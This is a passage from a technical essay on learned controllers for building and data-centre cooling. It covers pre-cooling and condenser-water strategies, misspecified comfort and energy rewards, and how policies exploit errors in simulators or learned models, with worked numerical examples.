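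Both mechanisms are sound, but Google published no separate measurement of the winter strategy. Gamble and Gao report that the whole system improved on past performance, measured in kilowatts per ton, by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later. The baseline is the data centres' performance before the system took control. BCOOLER's trials alternated between the new controller and the old rules in the same season, but this comparison did not, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the gain.

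The advice to spread the cooling load across more equipment came from an older system, developed in 2016, that recommended settings for operators to carry out. The cube law makes this good general advice for tower fans, but not for chillers with dedicated pumps. Gamble and Gao mention only "equipment", so it is unclear how much of the practice would carry over to another plant.

It is debatable whether the 2018 system used reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao never use the term. They describe neural networks that predict how each combination of actions will affect future energy use, and a program that picks the best combination within the safety limits. An engineer could build that with ordinary supervised learning and a search. But Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER reinforcement learning and describe its core algorithm as similar to Google's. They justify the label by pointing out that BCOOLER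 repeatedly evaluates its current policy on new data and then improves it, a standard scheme called policy iteration. Google's system also improved as its training set grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million, which is consistent with policy iteration but doesn't prove it.

Poor documentation is a wider problem with these systems. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that critics faulted Google's 2016 claim that its advisory system cut cooling energy by 40% for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The paper contrasts this claim with a well-documented 17.9% cost reduction in Google's data centres from model predictive control, which uses an explicit model of the plant to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The physical explanation for the cold-water strategy in winter holds whichever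 method found the strategy, but the claim that reinforcement learning found it rests mainly on Luo and colleagues' later description.

### Cooling a room before it needs it

ASHRAE distinguishes static optimisation, which finds the best settings for the current moment, from dynamic optimisation, which accounts for how current decisions affect later ones. The trade-offs between fans and chillers are mostly static. A controller needs dynamic optimisation when the building or a tank can store cooling, and the resulting strategies can look much stranger.

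*A TELUS AI agent approached sustainability like a chess game* (Woods, 2021) describes a learning controller that the Canadian telecoms company TELUS tested in a small data centre with one server and one cooling unit. The controller received the day's weather forecast and, every minute, a new reading of the room's temperature. After each reading, it chose whether to run the compressor, blow in outdoor air or do neither. Blowing in outdoor air used less electricity than running the compressor, but the fan still used some.

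In a simulator, the controller let the room warm up through the morning until it was close to the permitted limit, then held it there with short bursts of cooling. The unit's normal program cooled the room by four degrees whenever it came near the limit. The lasting saving comes from keeping the room warmer on average. Air at 20°C carries more than twice as much heat out of a room at 27°C as out of one at 23°C, because the temperature difference is seven degrees instead of three. Less heat also leaks in through the walls on a hot day, and the compressor works across a smaller temperature difference. Woods attributes the saving to not cooling the room more than necessary, which is only part of the explanation, because a room cooled four degrees more than necessary then needs no cooling for a while.

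The strategy also has drawbacks that an energy meter does not show. A room close to its temperature limit gives staff less time to react if the cooling fails, and frequent short bursts may wear the compressor.

The controller's other notable strategy was nearly the opposite. At around five in the morning, when the outdoor air was near its coldest and the room was already cool, it started blowing in outdoor air and continued until mid-afternoon. This baffled the team at first. Vincent Zha, a data scientist at TELUS, explained that the controller did this when the forecast showed a very hot afternoon. The early cooling meant the room needed the compressor later in the day.

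Engineers call this pre-cooling. The walls, floor and equipment store the cold, and some of it leaks away before the afternoon. Let $e_f$ be the heat that outdoor air removes per unit of electricity, $e_c$ the same for the compressor, and $s$ the share of the stored cooling that survives until the room needs it. Storing an amount $Q$ costs $Q/e_f$ in electricity and later saves $sQ/e_c$, so pre-cooling pays when

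$$s > \frac{e_c}{e_f}.$$

Suppose the fan removes 12 kWh of heat per kWh of electricity and the compressor removes 3. Storing 10 kWh of cooling then takes 0.83 kWh of electricity. If 60% of the stored cooling remains when it is needed, the compressor uses 2 kWh less, for a net saving of 1.17 kWh. If only 20% remains, the compressor uses 0.67 kWh less and the strategy loses 0.16 kWh. The strategy breaks even at 25%.

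The formula shows why the two strategies do not contradict each other. If the afternoon will be mild enough for outdoor air to cool the building, early cooling saves no compressor energy and only wastes fan power. If the afternoon will be hot, low-energy cooling is available only in the morning. Running the fan until mid-afternoon makes sense as long as the outdoor air is cooler than the room, which is easy to check with two thermometers.

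The evidence that TELUS saved energy in practice is much weaker than the explanation. The reported reduction of 2 to 15% comes from the simulator. Two months later the team ran the controller in the real room, and Woods reports that the test validated the simulated results. He doesn't report a measured saving, how long the test lasted, what the team compared the controller with, or whether the dawn cooling occurred in the real room. The physics makes a saving likely on suitable days, but its size depends on how well the room holds the cold, which a simulator can get wrong.

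BCOOLER could not have learned this strategy, because in its 15-minute forecasts cooling at dawn would have appeared as a cost with no benefit.

### Storing cold water for the expensive hours

A tank of chilled water can store cooling longer than a room can, and with less loss. Guo, Coffman and Barooah (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of a District Cooling Energy Plant*, simulated a plant with such a tank and up to seven chillers, under an electricity price that changed through the day. They fitted the model to data from a school campus in Singapore. At times the chillers made more cold water than the buildings needed, which would look wasteful to anyone who did not know the electricity price.

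The rule-based controller in the study filled the tank whenever electricity cost less than its average over the previous four hours, and drew on the tank whenever it cost more. It started using the cold water as soon as the price rose, so it sometimes had none left when the price peaked. The learned policy had the same price information but kept enough in reserve for the peak. It cut the weekly bill from $2,214 to $2,051, or about 7%. It also started and stopped the chillers less often, although the reward did not penalize starts and stops.

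The result is about cost, and a strategy can cut a bill without cutting energy use. A tank saves energy only if the chillers fill it under better conditions than they would otherwise run in, for example at night, when the condenser water is colder. ASHRAE mentions this benefit in its definition of pre-cooling.

The saving also does not seem to be specific to reinforcement learning. Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC*, compared a learned policy with model predictive control on a simulated plant of the same type. Both cut costs by 16 to 18% relative to a rule-based controller. Model predictive control was given perfect forecasts, which no real plant has. The learned policy needed far less computation to choose each action, but this time it switched the chillers more often than model predictive control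 did. Most of the saving probably came from having a tank and planning its use, and either method can do that planning.

### How new the strategies were

The engineering literature had described the condenser water trade-off decades before BCOOLER. Braun and Diderrich set out a method for it in 1990, in a paper called *Near-optimal control of cooling towers for chilled-water systems*. As ASHRAE explains it, the method does away with the temperature setpoint altogether. It sets the tower's airflow directly from the load:

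$$G = 1 - \beta\,(L_{\text{cap}} - L).$$

Here $G$ is the airflow as a fraction of the maximum, $L$ is the load as a fraction of the plant's capacity, $L_{\text{cap}}$ is the load at which the tower reaches full airflow, and $\beta$ is the slope. For example, with $L_{\text{cap}} = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1.2$, a plant at half load would use 52% of the maximum airflow. Engineers can estimate both constants from design data: the ratio of chiller power to fan power, the chiller's sensitivity to condenser water temperature, and how close the tower can bring the water to the wet-bulb temperature. The formula holds above about a quarter of full load.

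The formula leaves out the weather because it makes little difference to the best airflow. In ASHRAE's example, a change of 20°F in the wet-bulb temperature moves the best airflow by only about 5% of the tower's capacity, and ignoring the change raises the plant's power use by less than 1%. If the airflow stays about the same while the air gets colder, the water gets colder too, so a plant following the 1990 method would automatically make colder water in winter. A fixed setpoint instead slows the fans on cold days, when making cold water takes little energy.

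Others soon took up the idea. A 1997 patent from Schwedler and a co-inventor, *Near optimization of cooling tower condenser water*, covers a way to calculate the water temperature that minimises the combined energy use of the chiller and tower. Schwedler worked for Trane, which later tested BCOOLER with DeepMind and Google. In Britain, *Energy performance evaluation of set point control and near optimal control* (1997) compared controlling the fans by load with the simpler method of lowering the fixed setpoint to suit conditions for most of the year. *Set-point and near optimal control for cooling towers* (De Saulles and Pearson, 1998) described tests of the same two methods by BSRIA, a building services research body.

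Pre-cooling is not new to the literature either. ASHRAE's handbook covers it, along with forecasts and methods for planning over a day or a billing period. Zha called the dawn cooling "truly an innovation", and it was new for that unit, whose standard program did not use the forecast. In these cases, the strategies seem to have been surprising because of local practice more than any gap in engineering knowledge. When a policy recommends something odd, an auditor who searches the handbooks may therefore find both the mechanism and the conditions under which it fails.

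Many plants had not adopted these methods, even though they were decades old. ASHRAE notes that operators often still hold the condenser water at a constant temperature. Estimating a plant's constants from its own measurements saves somewhat more energy than using design data, but it takes considerable time and expertise, and ASHRAE warns that it may not be worth the cost unless the plant's own staff do it. A learning controller could help by fitting itself to the plant and refitting as the equipment ages. BCOOLER did adapt in this way, but it also needed a good deal of expert labour, and Luo and colleagues conclude that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked without significant changes.

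BCOOLER's trials measured its savings against the plants' existing rules. The developers had improved those rules before the trials began, so the savings would probably have been larger at an average plant, but the condenser water setpoint in the published data was still fixed. Nobody tested BCOOLER against a plant running Braun and Diderrich's formula, which needs little more than a measurement of the load and might have captured much of the gain from colder water. The formula would not have coordinated the pumps, the chilled water temperature and the towers all at once, and nobody has measured the value of doing so.

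Recent reviews suggest that well-documented field cases are still scarce. Rawat finds that field applications of reinforcement learning are rare outside games, robotics and language models, and that few of them are adequately documented. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that algorithms for learned cooling control have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. It adds that researchers who predict a data centre's behaviour rarely go on to measure the energy saved.

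## When the reward leaves out something that matters

Some strategies that look wrong really are wrong, because the training reward omits or misweights something the owner or occupants care about. Under such a misspecified reward, a policy can raise its score while making the building worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, who call a reward function hackable if optimising it can decrease the true reward. It adds that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. An auditor therefore needs to know whether an omission changes which policy scores best.

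A common reward for buildings, in the form given by the review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), is

$$r_t = -w_E\,c_t P_t\,\Delta t \;-\; w_C \sum_{z} V_{z,t}.$$

Here $P_t$ is the equipment's electrical power, $c_t$ the price of electricity, $\Delta t$ the length of a step and $V_{z,t}$ the comfort violation in zone $z$, such as the number of degrees outside the permitted range. The two weights may not reflect what the owner would pay for comfort. $V_{z,t}$ may leave out some kinds of discomfort, and $P_t$ may include only part of the equipment's power.

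### What a degree is worth

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) measured how much the weight matters. They simulated a 192 m² house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating, using BOPTEST, a public set of detailed building simulators for comparing controllers. Every 15 minutes, a controller chose how hard to run the heat pump. The permitted temperature band was centred on 22.5°C and narrower when the family was at home.

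Liebeskind and colleagues compared two formulations of the same problem. The soft formulation minimises energy plus a weight $w$ times the comfort violation, while the hard one minimises energy while allowing no violation. They applied both to model predictive control and to two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, with twelve soft weights from 0.02 to 2. With their scaling, a weight of 1 makes one degree-hour of discomfort (one degree outside the comfort band for one hour) count as much as 4 kWh of electricity in this house.

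These are the averages over three two-week tests, with the soft controllers at the largest weight:

| Controller | Electricity, kWh/m² | Discomfort, degree-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard feedback controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Model predictive control, soft | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, soft | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, soft | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| Model predictive control, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, hard | 2.81 | 7.5 |
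| DDPG, hard | 2.76 | 12.7 |

Changing from the soft to the hard formulation raised energy use by 7% in model predictive control and by 30 to 33% in the reinforcement learning controllers. The three soft controllers differed by at most 2%. Compared with the standard controller, SAC used about 16% less electricity in the soft formulation and about 12% more in the hard one, so whether learning appeared to save energy depended on the formulation.

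At the lowest weights on discomfort, the optimal policy was not to heat the house at all. Discomfort came to 2,390 degree-hours in two weeks, an average of about seven degrees outside the comfort band. An engineer who found the heat pump off for two weeks in winter would suspect a broken algorithm, but the policy would be correctly optimizing the objective it was given.

Very large weights on discomfort have the opposite effect. Liebeskind and colleagues also trained SAC with a weight of 100, which makes a degree-hour count as much as 400 kWh. The resulting controller used about 154 kWh more per fortnight than the hard version of model predictive control and avoided only about half a degree-hour of discomfort. The extra heating still improved the score, because at this weight the avoided discomfort counted for about 200 kWh.

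An odd policy may come from the objective, in which case any good optimiser would produce something similar. Auditors can check this by giving the same objective to a different optimiser, such as model predictive control. If the odd behaviour persists, replacing the learning algorithm is unlikely to help.

The evidence for this comes from one simulated house with perfect weather forecasts, and the 2% figure applies only at the largest soft weight. Below a weight of about 0.16, the algorithms could differ a lot at the same weight. At a weight of 0.07, for example, model predictive control left the heating off while the learners used it. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that model predictive control looked only 24 hours ahead. The algorithm clearly mattered in the hard formulation, where SAC used 22% more energy than model predictive control and still left more discomfort.

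Papers rarely examine weights this closely. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Togashi of reward design in HVAC control, which found 68 different reward structures in 79 studies, with weights chosen by trial. They add that most papers report a single weight. A single weight means little unless the reader knows where it falls on the curve. In the Brussels house, most of the change in energy use came between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. In that range, avoiding one more degree-hour took between 0.1 and 0.6 kWh. Going from a weight of 2 to the hard formulation took 13 kWh per degree-hour avoided in model predictive control, 25 in SAC and 75 in DDPG.

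A weight that balances energy and comfort well in one building may not suit another, because a large building's energy term can be much larger than its comfort term. *Building2Building* divides each term by a typical value for the building, so that one weight can express a similar trade-off across thousands of simulated buildings. Someone still has to choose that weight by deciding how much comfort matters relative to energy use.

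### Gaps in the comfort measure

Even with a well-chosen weight, the comfort term can be zero when people are uncomfortable. Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, trained policies to choose the heating and cooling setpoints of a simulated single-storey building of 464 m². They measured comfort by the predicted percentage of people dissatisfied (PPD), an index that estimates how many people would find the conditions uncomfortable. With their published weights, the reward is

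$$r_t = -0.00005\,P_t - 0.05\,\text{PPD}_t,$$

where $P_t$ is in watts and the second term applies only when people are present and PPD exceeds 20%.

A room where 19% of people would be dissatisfied therefore scores the same as one where 5% would be, so a policy that maximises this reward will let conditions drift towards the 20% limit whenever this saves power. Jang and colleagues took that limit from ASHRAE's comfort guidelines, where it marks acceptable conditions, but in the reward it works more like a target.

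Crossing the threshold adds a penalty of 1, equivalent to 20 kW of electrical power, or 43 watts per square metre of the building. Each further percentage point adds the equivalent of only 1 kW. Suppose PPD is 30% on a hot afternoon, and an extra 15 kW of power would bring it down to 19%. That would reduce the penalty by the equivalent of 30 kW, so the policy should cool hard. On a slightly hotter afternoon, an extra 10 kW might bring PPD down only from 30% to 22%. That would reduce the penalty by the equivalent of 8 kW, so the policy should save the power and leave PPD at 30%. An observer would see the equipment work hard on one afternoon and hold back on a hotter one. A perfect optimiser would behave this way, but a trained policy may not follow the formula so closely.

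Ignoring discomfort in an empty building is more sensible, since nobody is there to feel it. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Management in IoT-Enabled Renewable Energy Communities* does the same for homes, setting the temperature score to zero when everyone is out. But a room may take hours to recover before people return. A policy that plans far enough ahead will account for their discomfort on arrival and start heating or cooling early. A policy with a horizon as short as BCOOLER's 15 minutes would start too late. The rule also depends on the occupancy count, so if the sensors miss a night cleaner, the cleaner's discomfort doesn't affect the reward.

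A reward can also hide one uncomfortable room by adding up or averaging across rooms. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) adds up how many degrees each of eight zones is outside 20 to 26°C. One bedroom four degrees too cold then scores the same as four rooms one degree too cold, although the bedroom's occupant is probably worse off. A policy may score best by leaving the room that is hardest to heat too cold. Squaring the deviations, as *Building2Building* does, would make the single cold bedroom count four times as much as the four slightly cool rooms. The residential study also leaves out humidity and air movement, because its test system lacked the sensors for them.

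A cap on the penalty creates a similar problem. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning controller for the chilled water valves in a hotel. Its comfort penalty reaches its maximum at two degrees from the target, so a room six degrees off gets the same penalty as a room two degrees off. In one simulated training run, the policy spent between 11% and 51% of its steps beyond two degrees, where the comfort penalty was constant and so gave no guidance on which way to change the temperature.

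The cap is especially risky if the reward also includes a bonus for using less energy than a target. The bonus can then exceed the largest possible comfort penalty, so the best policy is to close the valve and let the room overheat. Ali and colleagues identified this problem and set the bonus to zero, but kept a penalty for using more than the target.

### When discomfort reduces the energy penalty

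Some rewards mix comfort and energy in a single term, which makes mistakes harder to see. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, used

$$r = -\omega\lambda_P\frac{P}{\sqrt{1+C}} - (1-\omega)\lambda_C C.$$

Here $P$ is the heat pump's power in watts and $C$ is the average comfort violation across the zones in degrees. The weight $\omega$ sets the importance of energy, and $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_C$ scale the two terms. Dividing by $\sqrt{1+C}$ makes electricity count for less when rooms are uncomfortable, so the policy will use more of it to restore comfort.

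The same division also gives discomfort a benefit. Differentiating with respect to $C$ while holding the power fixed gives

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial C} = \frac{\omega\lambda_P P}{2(1+C)^{3/2}} - (1-\omega)\lambda_C.$$

The first part is the reduction in the energy penalty and the second is the ordinary penalty for discomfort. More discomfort raises the reward whenever the first part is larger, which happens when

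$$P > \frac{2(1-\omega)\lambda_C}{\omega\lambda_P}\,(1+C)^{3/2}.$$

To put numbers on this, one can estimate the scaling factors from the average rewards, powers and violations that Manjavacas and colleagues report for their pilot study. A rough fit gives $\lambda_P$ of about 0.001 per watt and $\lambda_C$ of about 1 per degree. They set $\omega$ to 0.5 in the pilot and 0.75 in the main study. If the scaling factors were the same in both, more discomfort raises the reward above these powers:

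| Average violation already present | $\omega = 0.5$ | $\omega = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 2.0 kW | 0.7 kW |
| 0.5°C | 3.7 kW | 1.2 kW |
| 1°C | 5.7 kW | 1.9 kW |

With $\omega$ at 0.75 and the heat pump drawing 2 kW, the reward is −1.50 when every room is comfortable. It rises to a maximum of −1.31 at an average violation of about 1.1°C, then falls back to −1.50 at 3°C.

This is a check on the formula, and Manjavacas and colleagues report no policy that exploited it. Their chosen controller mostly kept rooms within or close to the permitted range, in simulation and in an occupied house. In the pilot, average power was 300 to 360 W, far below the 2 kW threshold. Power also doesn't normally stay fixed as discomfort grows, because letting a cold house get colder usually saves electricity.

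To exploit the formula, a policy would have to combine high power with discomfort. It could overheat the house, since $C$ also counts rooms that are too warm, or close the valve to one room while heating the others. In a house with seven zones, leaving one room two degrees too cold gives an average violation of 0.29°C. At 2 kW, this improves the reward from −1.50 to −1.39. Without the square root, the same violation would worsen it to −1.57.

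Removing the square root solves the problem, and a larger comfort weight can still make the policy spend more when rooms are uncomfortable. To keep the square root, the developers would need $(1-\omega)\lambda_C$ to be at least half of $\omega\lambda_P$ times the heat pump's maximum power. With a 5 kW maximum and $\omega = 0.75$, $\lambda_C$ would have to be at least 7.5, compared with the estimate of about 1.

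### What the energy meter covers

BCOOLER's reward left out the air handlers' fans. Leaving them out was convenient because BCOOLER controlled only the plant. At the university site, the plant also served several buildings, so including the fans would have required readings from each building.

The same problem occurs with server fans in data centres. Warmer air reduces the cooling plant's work, but it may make the server fans speed up. Operators usually count the fans' electricity as computing, which can distort the common efficiency measure of total power divided by computing power. Suppose a site draws 1,300 kW, including 1,000 kW for computing, so the ratio is 1.30. Warmer air saves 20 kW of cooling but adds 30 kW at the server fans. Total power rises to 1,310 kW, yet the ratio improves to 1.27 because the extra fan power counts as computing.

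If a reward counts only electricity, a policy can improve its score by burning more of another fuel, such as gas. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) models buildings in which gas heats the water and electricity runs the compressors, pumps and fans. The policy controls the temperatures of the hot water and the supply air because these affect the balance between gas and electricity. Its reward includes energy cost and carbon emissions as well as comfort.

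Energy meters do not measure water use. If a cooling tower rejects 2,050 kW of heat entirely by evaporation, it uses about three cubic metres of water an hour. Making the condenser water colder does not necessarily change that rate much, because the tower still has to reject nearly the same amount of heat. The omission matters more in a plant that can switch between evaporative towers and dry coolers. The towers often use less electricity, so a policy rewarded only for saving electricity would tend to use them even during a drought.

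Equipment wear also costs money, but much later. Manjavacas and colleagues let their policy act only every 30 minutes, partly because more frequent actions could start the compressor more often. Their reward has no term for wear, and they suggest penalising compressor starts in future work. The hotel valve controller's reward does penalise valve movement.

The energy and comfort terms in a reward can both leave out humidity and fresh air. A cooling coil removes moisture when its surface is colder than the dew point, the temperature at which water starts to condense from the air. Warmer chilled water saves energy by reducing the chiller's lift, but it may leave the air damp even at the right temperature. Bringing in less outdoor air on a hot day also saves energy, but it can make rooms stuffy. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their reward leaves out indoor air quality and suggest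 adding it as a reward term or a constraint.

Widening the boundary can make learning harder. If the plant draws 400 kW of a building's 2,000 kW, a 2% saving in the plant is only 8 kW, which changes in the use of lifts, lights and kitchens can easily hide. Developers can train the policy on the plant's meter, where it may learn more, and check the result against the whole building's meter.

### Repairs and their limits

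The easiest fix is to check the reward formula before training. Developers can calculate the score of some deliberately bad policies, such as switching everything off or neglecting one room, and see whether any scores higher than ordinary operation. They can also check that more discomfort always lowers the score at every power level the equipment can draw. These checks would reveal the closed-valve and square-root problems, but not a missing factor that nobody had thought of.

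Another fix is to replace a weight in the reward with a constraint. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes an approach that takes air quality out of the reward and enforces it outside the learned policy, so the policy cannot trade fresh air for energy savings. This works best for limits on actions. A program can block any setting below a minimum outdoor airflow, but it cannot guarantee as reliably that carbon dioxide will stay below a limit, because that depends on how many people enter the room.

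Luo and colleagues could likewise guarantee that BCOOLER's actions would stay within their limits, but not that future readings would. They had considered using penalties instead, but found it very hard to get specific values for them. Constraints were also hard to obtain, because the facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some of the resulting constraints conflicted, leaving BCOOLER with no permitted action, and others were so tight that the ordinary controller violated them too.

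A hard constraint in a learning algorithm may also act as a soft one. In the Brussels house, the hard versions of SAC and DDPG used a weight that rose during training as long as the house violated the comfort band. Some runs began with the house outside the band, so no policy could eliminate violations. The weight rose to its cap of 100 in every run, and the result depended on that cap.

Fixed limits outside the learned policy are more dependable, but each covers only what its designers anticipated. The hotel controller can't move a valve by more than ten percentage points at a time, whatever the policy recommends. This prevents sudden jumps, but a policy could still close a fully open valve in ten moves. So far nobody has carried out the controller's recommendations, so its effect on the hotel's comfort and energy use is unknown.

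*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging the real measures of success separately from the training reward. For a building, these include the whole building's energy and water use, the temperature and humidity of each room, carbon dioxide levels, compressor starts and complaints. The log should keep rooms separate, because a building average would hide the cold bedroom. Ali and colleagues go further by estimating savings with a separate model that takes no input from the controller.

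Logging detects a problem only after it has happened, and only if somebody checks the right quantity. It is also a less independent check if developers use it to choose between policies. If they train twenty policies and keep the one with the best logged comfort, that comfort measure becomes part of the objective, and whatever it leaves out can affect which policy they choose. Logging also requires working instruments. Ali and colleagues cannot yet assess the controller's effect on energy use at the hotel where it is making trial recommendations, because the meter needs repair.

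## When the policy exploits the simulator or learned model it was trained on

A reward can cover everything that matters and still produce a bad policy if the model that predicts the results is wrong. In *Investigations on the Influence of Model Accuracy in Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, Guo, Fu and colleagues trained a controller to set the speed of the fan that cools a one-room building, using a model fitted to a month of data to predict the room's temperature. The model's typical error on a test day was only 0.94°C, but it underestimated the temperature at low fan speeds. The controller learned to turn the fan down, because the model predicted that the room would stay below its upper limit while the fan used little power, but the room became very hot when the controller ran in the building, which was itself a more detailed simulation.

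An average error of 0.94°C on the test data can understate the model's error under the policy, because the policy does not produce conditions in the same proportions as the test data. Training favours the actions the model scores best, including some that score well only because the model is wrong about them.

### Why a search finds the errors

BCOOLER's search is a convenient case for working out the size of the effect. Suppose that 100,000 candidate settings would all use exactly the same power, so that there is nothing to save. Suppose also that each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5 kW. About half of the forecasts are too low, a few are much too low, and the program picks the lowest. On average, the chosen candidate appears to save

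$$\sigma\, m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100,000 draws it is about 4.39, so the apparent saving is 22 kW.

| Candidates compared | Apparent saving of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 kW |
| 10 | 7.7 kW |
| 100 | 12.5 kW |
| 1,000 | 16.2 kW |
| 10,000 | 19.3 kW |
| 100,000 | 22.0 kW |

In this example, the model's errors would average zero in a test on randomly chosen settings. The bias appears only in the forecasts that the search selects, which is why statisticians sometimes call it the optimiser's curse. Even cutting the list from 100,000 candidates to 100 removes less than half of the false saving.

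Real candidates do differ in how much power they use, and then the search finds some real savings along with the false ones. Let the true power vary across candidates with a standard deviation $\tau$, also normally distributed. The best forecast saving, relative to the average candidate, is then $m_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and on average a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of it is real. With the same 5 kW errors:

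| Standard deviation of true power | Forecast saving | Real saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kW | 22 kW | 0 kW |
| 2 kW | 24 kW | 3 kW |
| 5 kW | 31 kW | 16 kW |
| 10 kW | 49 kW | 39 kW |

A noisy model can still be useful for choosing settings, even if its forecast of the saving is far too high. The forecasts of 22 and 24 kW are almost the same, and an engineer could not tell from either one whether the plant could save any power.

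Correlated errors make the apparent saving smaller. If the model underestimates every candidate by 5 kW, the error cancels when the program compares them. When every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the apparent saving falls to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_N$, which is 15.5 kW at $\rho = 0.5$, 6.9 kW at 0.9 and 2.2 kW at 0.99. BCOOLER's errors were probably strongly correlated, because most of its candidates were close to the current settings and the same smooth networks scored them all. So 22 kW is closer to a worst case for errors of that size than to an estimate for the real plant.

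Correlation between neighbouring candidates also has a drawback, because a network may overestimate the savings across a whole region of settings, such as all those with a low condenser water flow. Thousands of candidates then have the same false saving, and the program may choose from that region every five minutes.

Training a policy in a simulator is also a search, although there is no explicit list of candidates. The algorithm tries actions over thousands or millions of steps and shifts towards the ones that score well. If the simulator underestimates the room's temperature at low fan speeds, those speeds score well, and nothing in the training distinguishes this error from a real saving.

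### What a penalty for disagreement can do

BCOOLER averages ten networks' power forecasts for each candidate and adds their standard deviation to the average. Both steps reduce the false saving.

If each network's errors have a standard deviation of 5 kW and are independent of the other nine networks' errors, averaging the ten predictions reduces the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, to 1.6 kW. The apparent saving of the best candidate then falls from 22 to 6.9 kW. The penalty raises all candidates' scores equally if the networks disagree equally about each one, so it changes the choice only when they disagree more about some candidates than about others. This is likely, since the networks should agree about settings the plant has often used.

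Suppose the networks' predictions have a spread of 2 kW for each of 99,900 familiar candidates and 10 kW for each of 100 strange ones, and that again none of the candidates saves anything. After averaging, the best familiar candidate appears to save about 2.8 kW and the best strange one about 7.9 kW, so without a penalty the program would usually choose a strange one. Subtracting the spreads leaves about 0.8 kW for the familiar candidate and −2.1 kW for the strange one, so with the penalty the program usually chooses a familiar one.

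This works only if the networks' mistakes are independent, but the networks learn from the same readings, so they may share mistakes. If the whole 5 kW error were common to all ten, their predictions would be identical, the penalty would be zero and the full 22 kW would return. Luo and colleagues' trials were too short to test the system with and without each of its parts, so nobody knows how much the penalty contributed.

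Daily retraining also protected BCOOLER. If the program chose a setting because the model underestimated the power it would use, the meter recorded the actual power, and the next day's model could correct the error. A policy trained entirely in a simulator gets no such correction. BCOOLER's reported savings also came from the plants' meters, so the model's forecasting errors cannot have inflated them.

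### A model that got cooling backwards

Some model errors are too systematic to treat as noise. In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) predicted the temperature of a bedroom in NEST, a research building in Dübendorf, Switzerland. They had more than three years of data, and their models forecast three days ahead in 15-minute steps. One type, an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences), fitted the training data very well but predicted higher temperatures with the cooling on than with the heating on.

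The likely cause is that people cool rooms in hot weather and heat them in cold weather, so the records show cooling mostly when rooms are warm. Di Natale and colleagues point out that such data rarely show, for instance, what heating does in summer. A network can predict the recorded temperatures from the season, the sun and the recent past without learning what the equipment does. BCOOLER's early models had a related fault, which was that they ignored their action inputs.

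Ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed the problem. Over three training runs, the LSTMs had an average loss of 0.76 on the training data, against 1.91 for the physically consistent networks that the paper proposes (both in thousandths, lower is better). On held-out data, the LSTMs averaged 2.17 and the consistent networks 1.78, but the best LSTM (1.92) did slightly better than the worst consistent network (1.93). The held-out data came from the same ordinary operation as the training data, so a model could predict it well even with the effect of cooling reversed.

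Di Natale and colleagues did not train a controller on the faulty model, but an example shows what one would learn. Suppose that the bedroom is at 26°C on a summer afternoon, the upper limit is 25°C, and the model forecasts 24.8°C with the cooling off and 26.3°C with it on. Under this forecast, switching the cooling off both improves comfort and saves energy, so the policy switches it off. The room then warms to 27°C. As long as the model still ranks the two options the same way, the policy keeps the cooling off, however hot the room gets. In a building that can heat and cool at any time of year, the policy might even turn on the heating.

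The energy meter would show a real saving, so only the room's thermometer would reveal the problem.

### Building the physics into the network

The remedy in the paper is to take the heating and cooling out of the neural network. A physically consistent network predicts the next temperature as

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + f_k + a\,u_k - b\,(T_k - T^{\text{out}}_k) - c\,(T_k - T^{\text{next}}_k).$$

Here $u_k$ is the heating power, which is negative for cooling, $T^{\text{out}}_k$ is the outdoor temperature and $T^{\text{next}}_k$ is the temperature of the neighbouring room. The term $f_k$ comes from a neural network that receives the sunshine and the time but not $u_k$, $T^{\text{out}}_k$ or $T^{\text{next}}_k$. Training sets the coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$ together with the network. For cooling, $d$ replaces $a$.

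Applying the equation repeatedly shows that one more unit of heating changes the temperature $j$ steps later by

$$a\,(1-b-c)^{\,j-1}.$$

This is positive if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive and $b + c < 1$. More heating then always means a warmer room, and more cooling means a cooler one, even in conditions the training data never covered.

Di Natale and colleagues chose starting values using the rules of thumb that full heating should warm the room by 1°C in two hours, and that the room should cool by 1.5°C in six hours when it is 25°C colder outside. With 15-minute steps, these give an $a$ of 0.125°C per step at full power and a $b$ of 0.0025. If $c$ is also 0.0025, a single 15-minute burst of full heating leaves the room 0.125°C warmer at first and still about 0.08°C warmer a day later, an effect that fades but cannot change sign.

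The structure also limits what a search can exploit. Errors in $f_k$ are the same for every sequence of heating and cooling, so they cancel when a controller compares two sequences, as the fully correlated errors do in the BCOOLER example. They can still matter near a comfort limit. If the network wrongly predicts that the room will stay cool by itself, the controller may not turn on the cooling.

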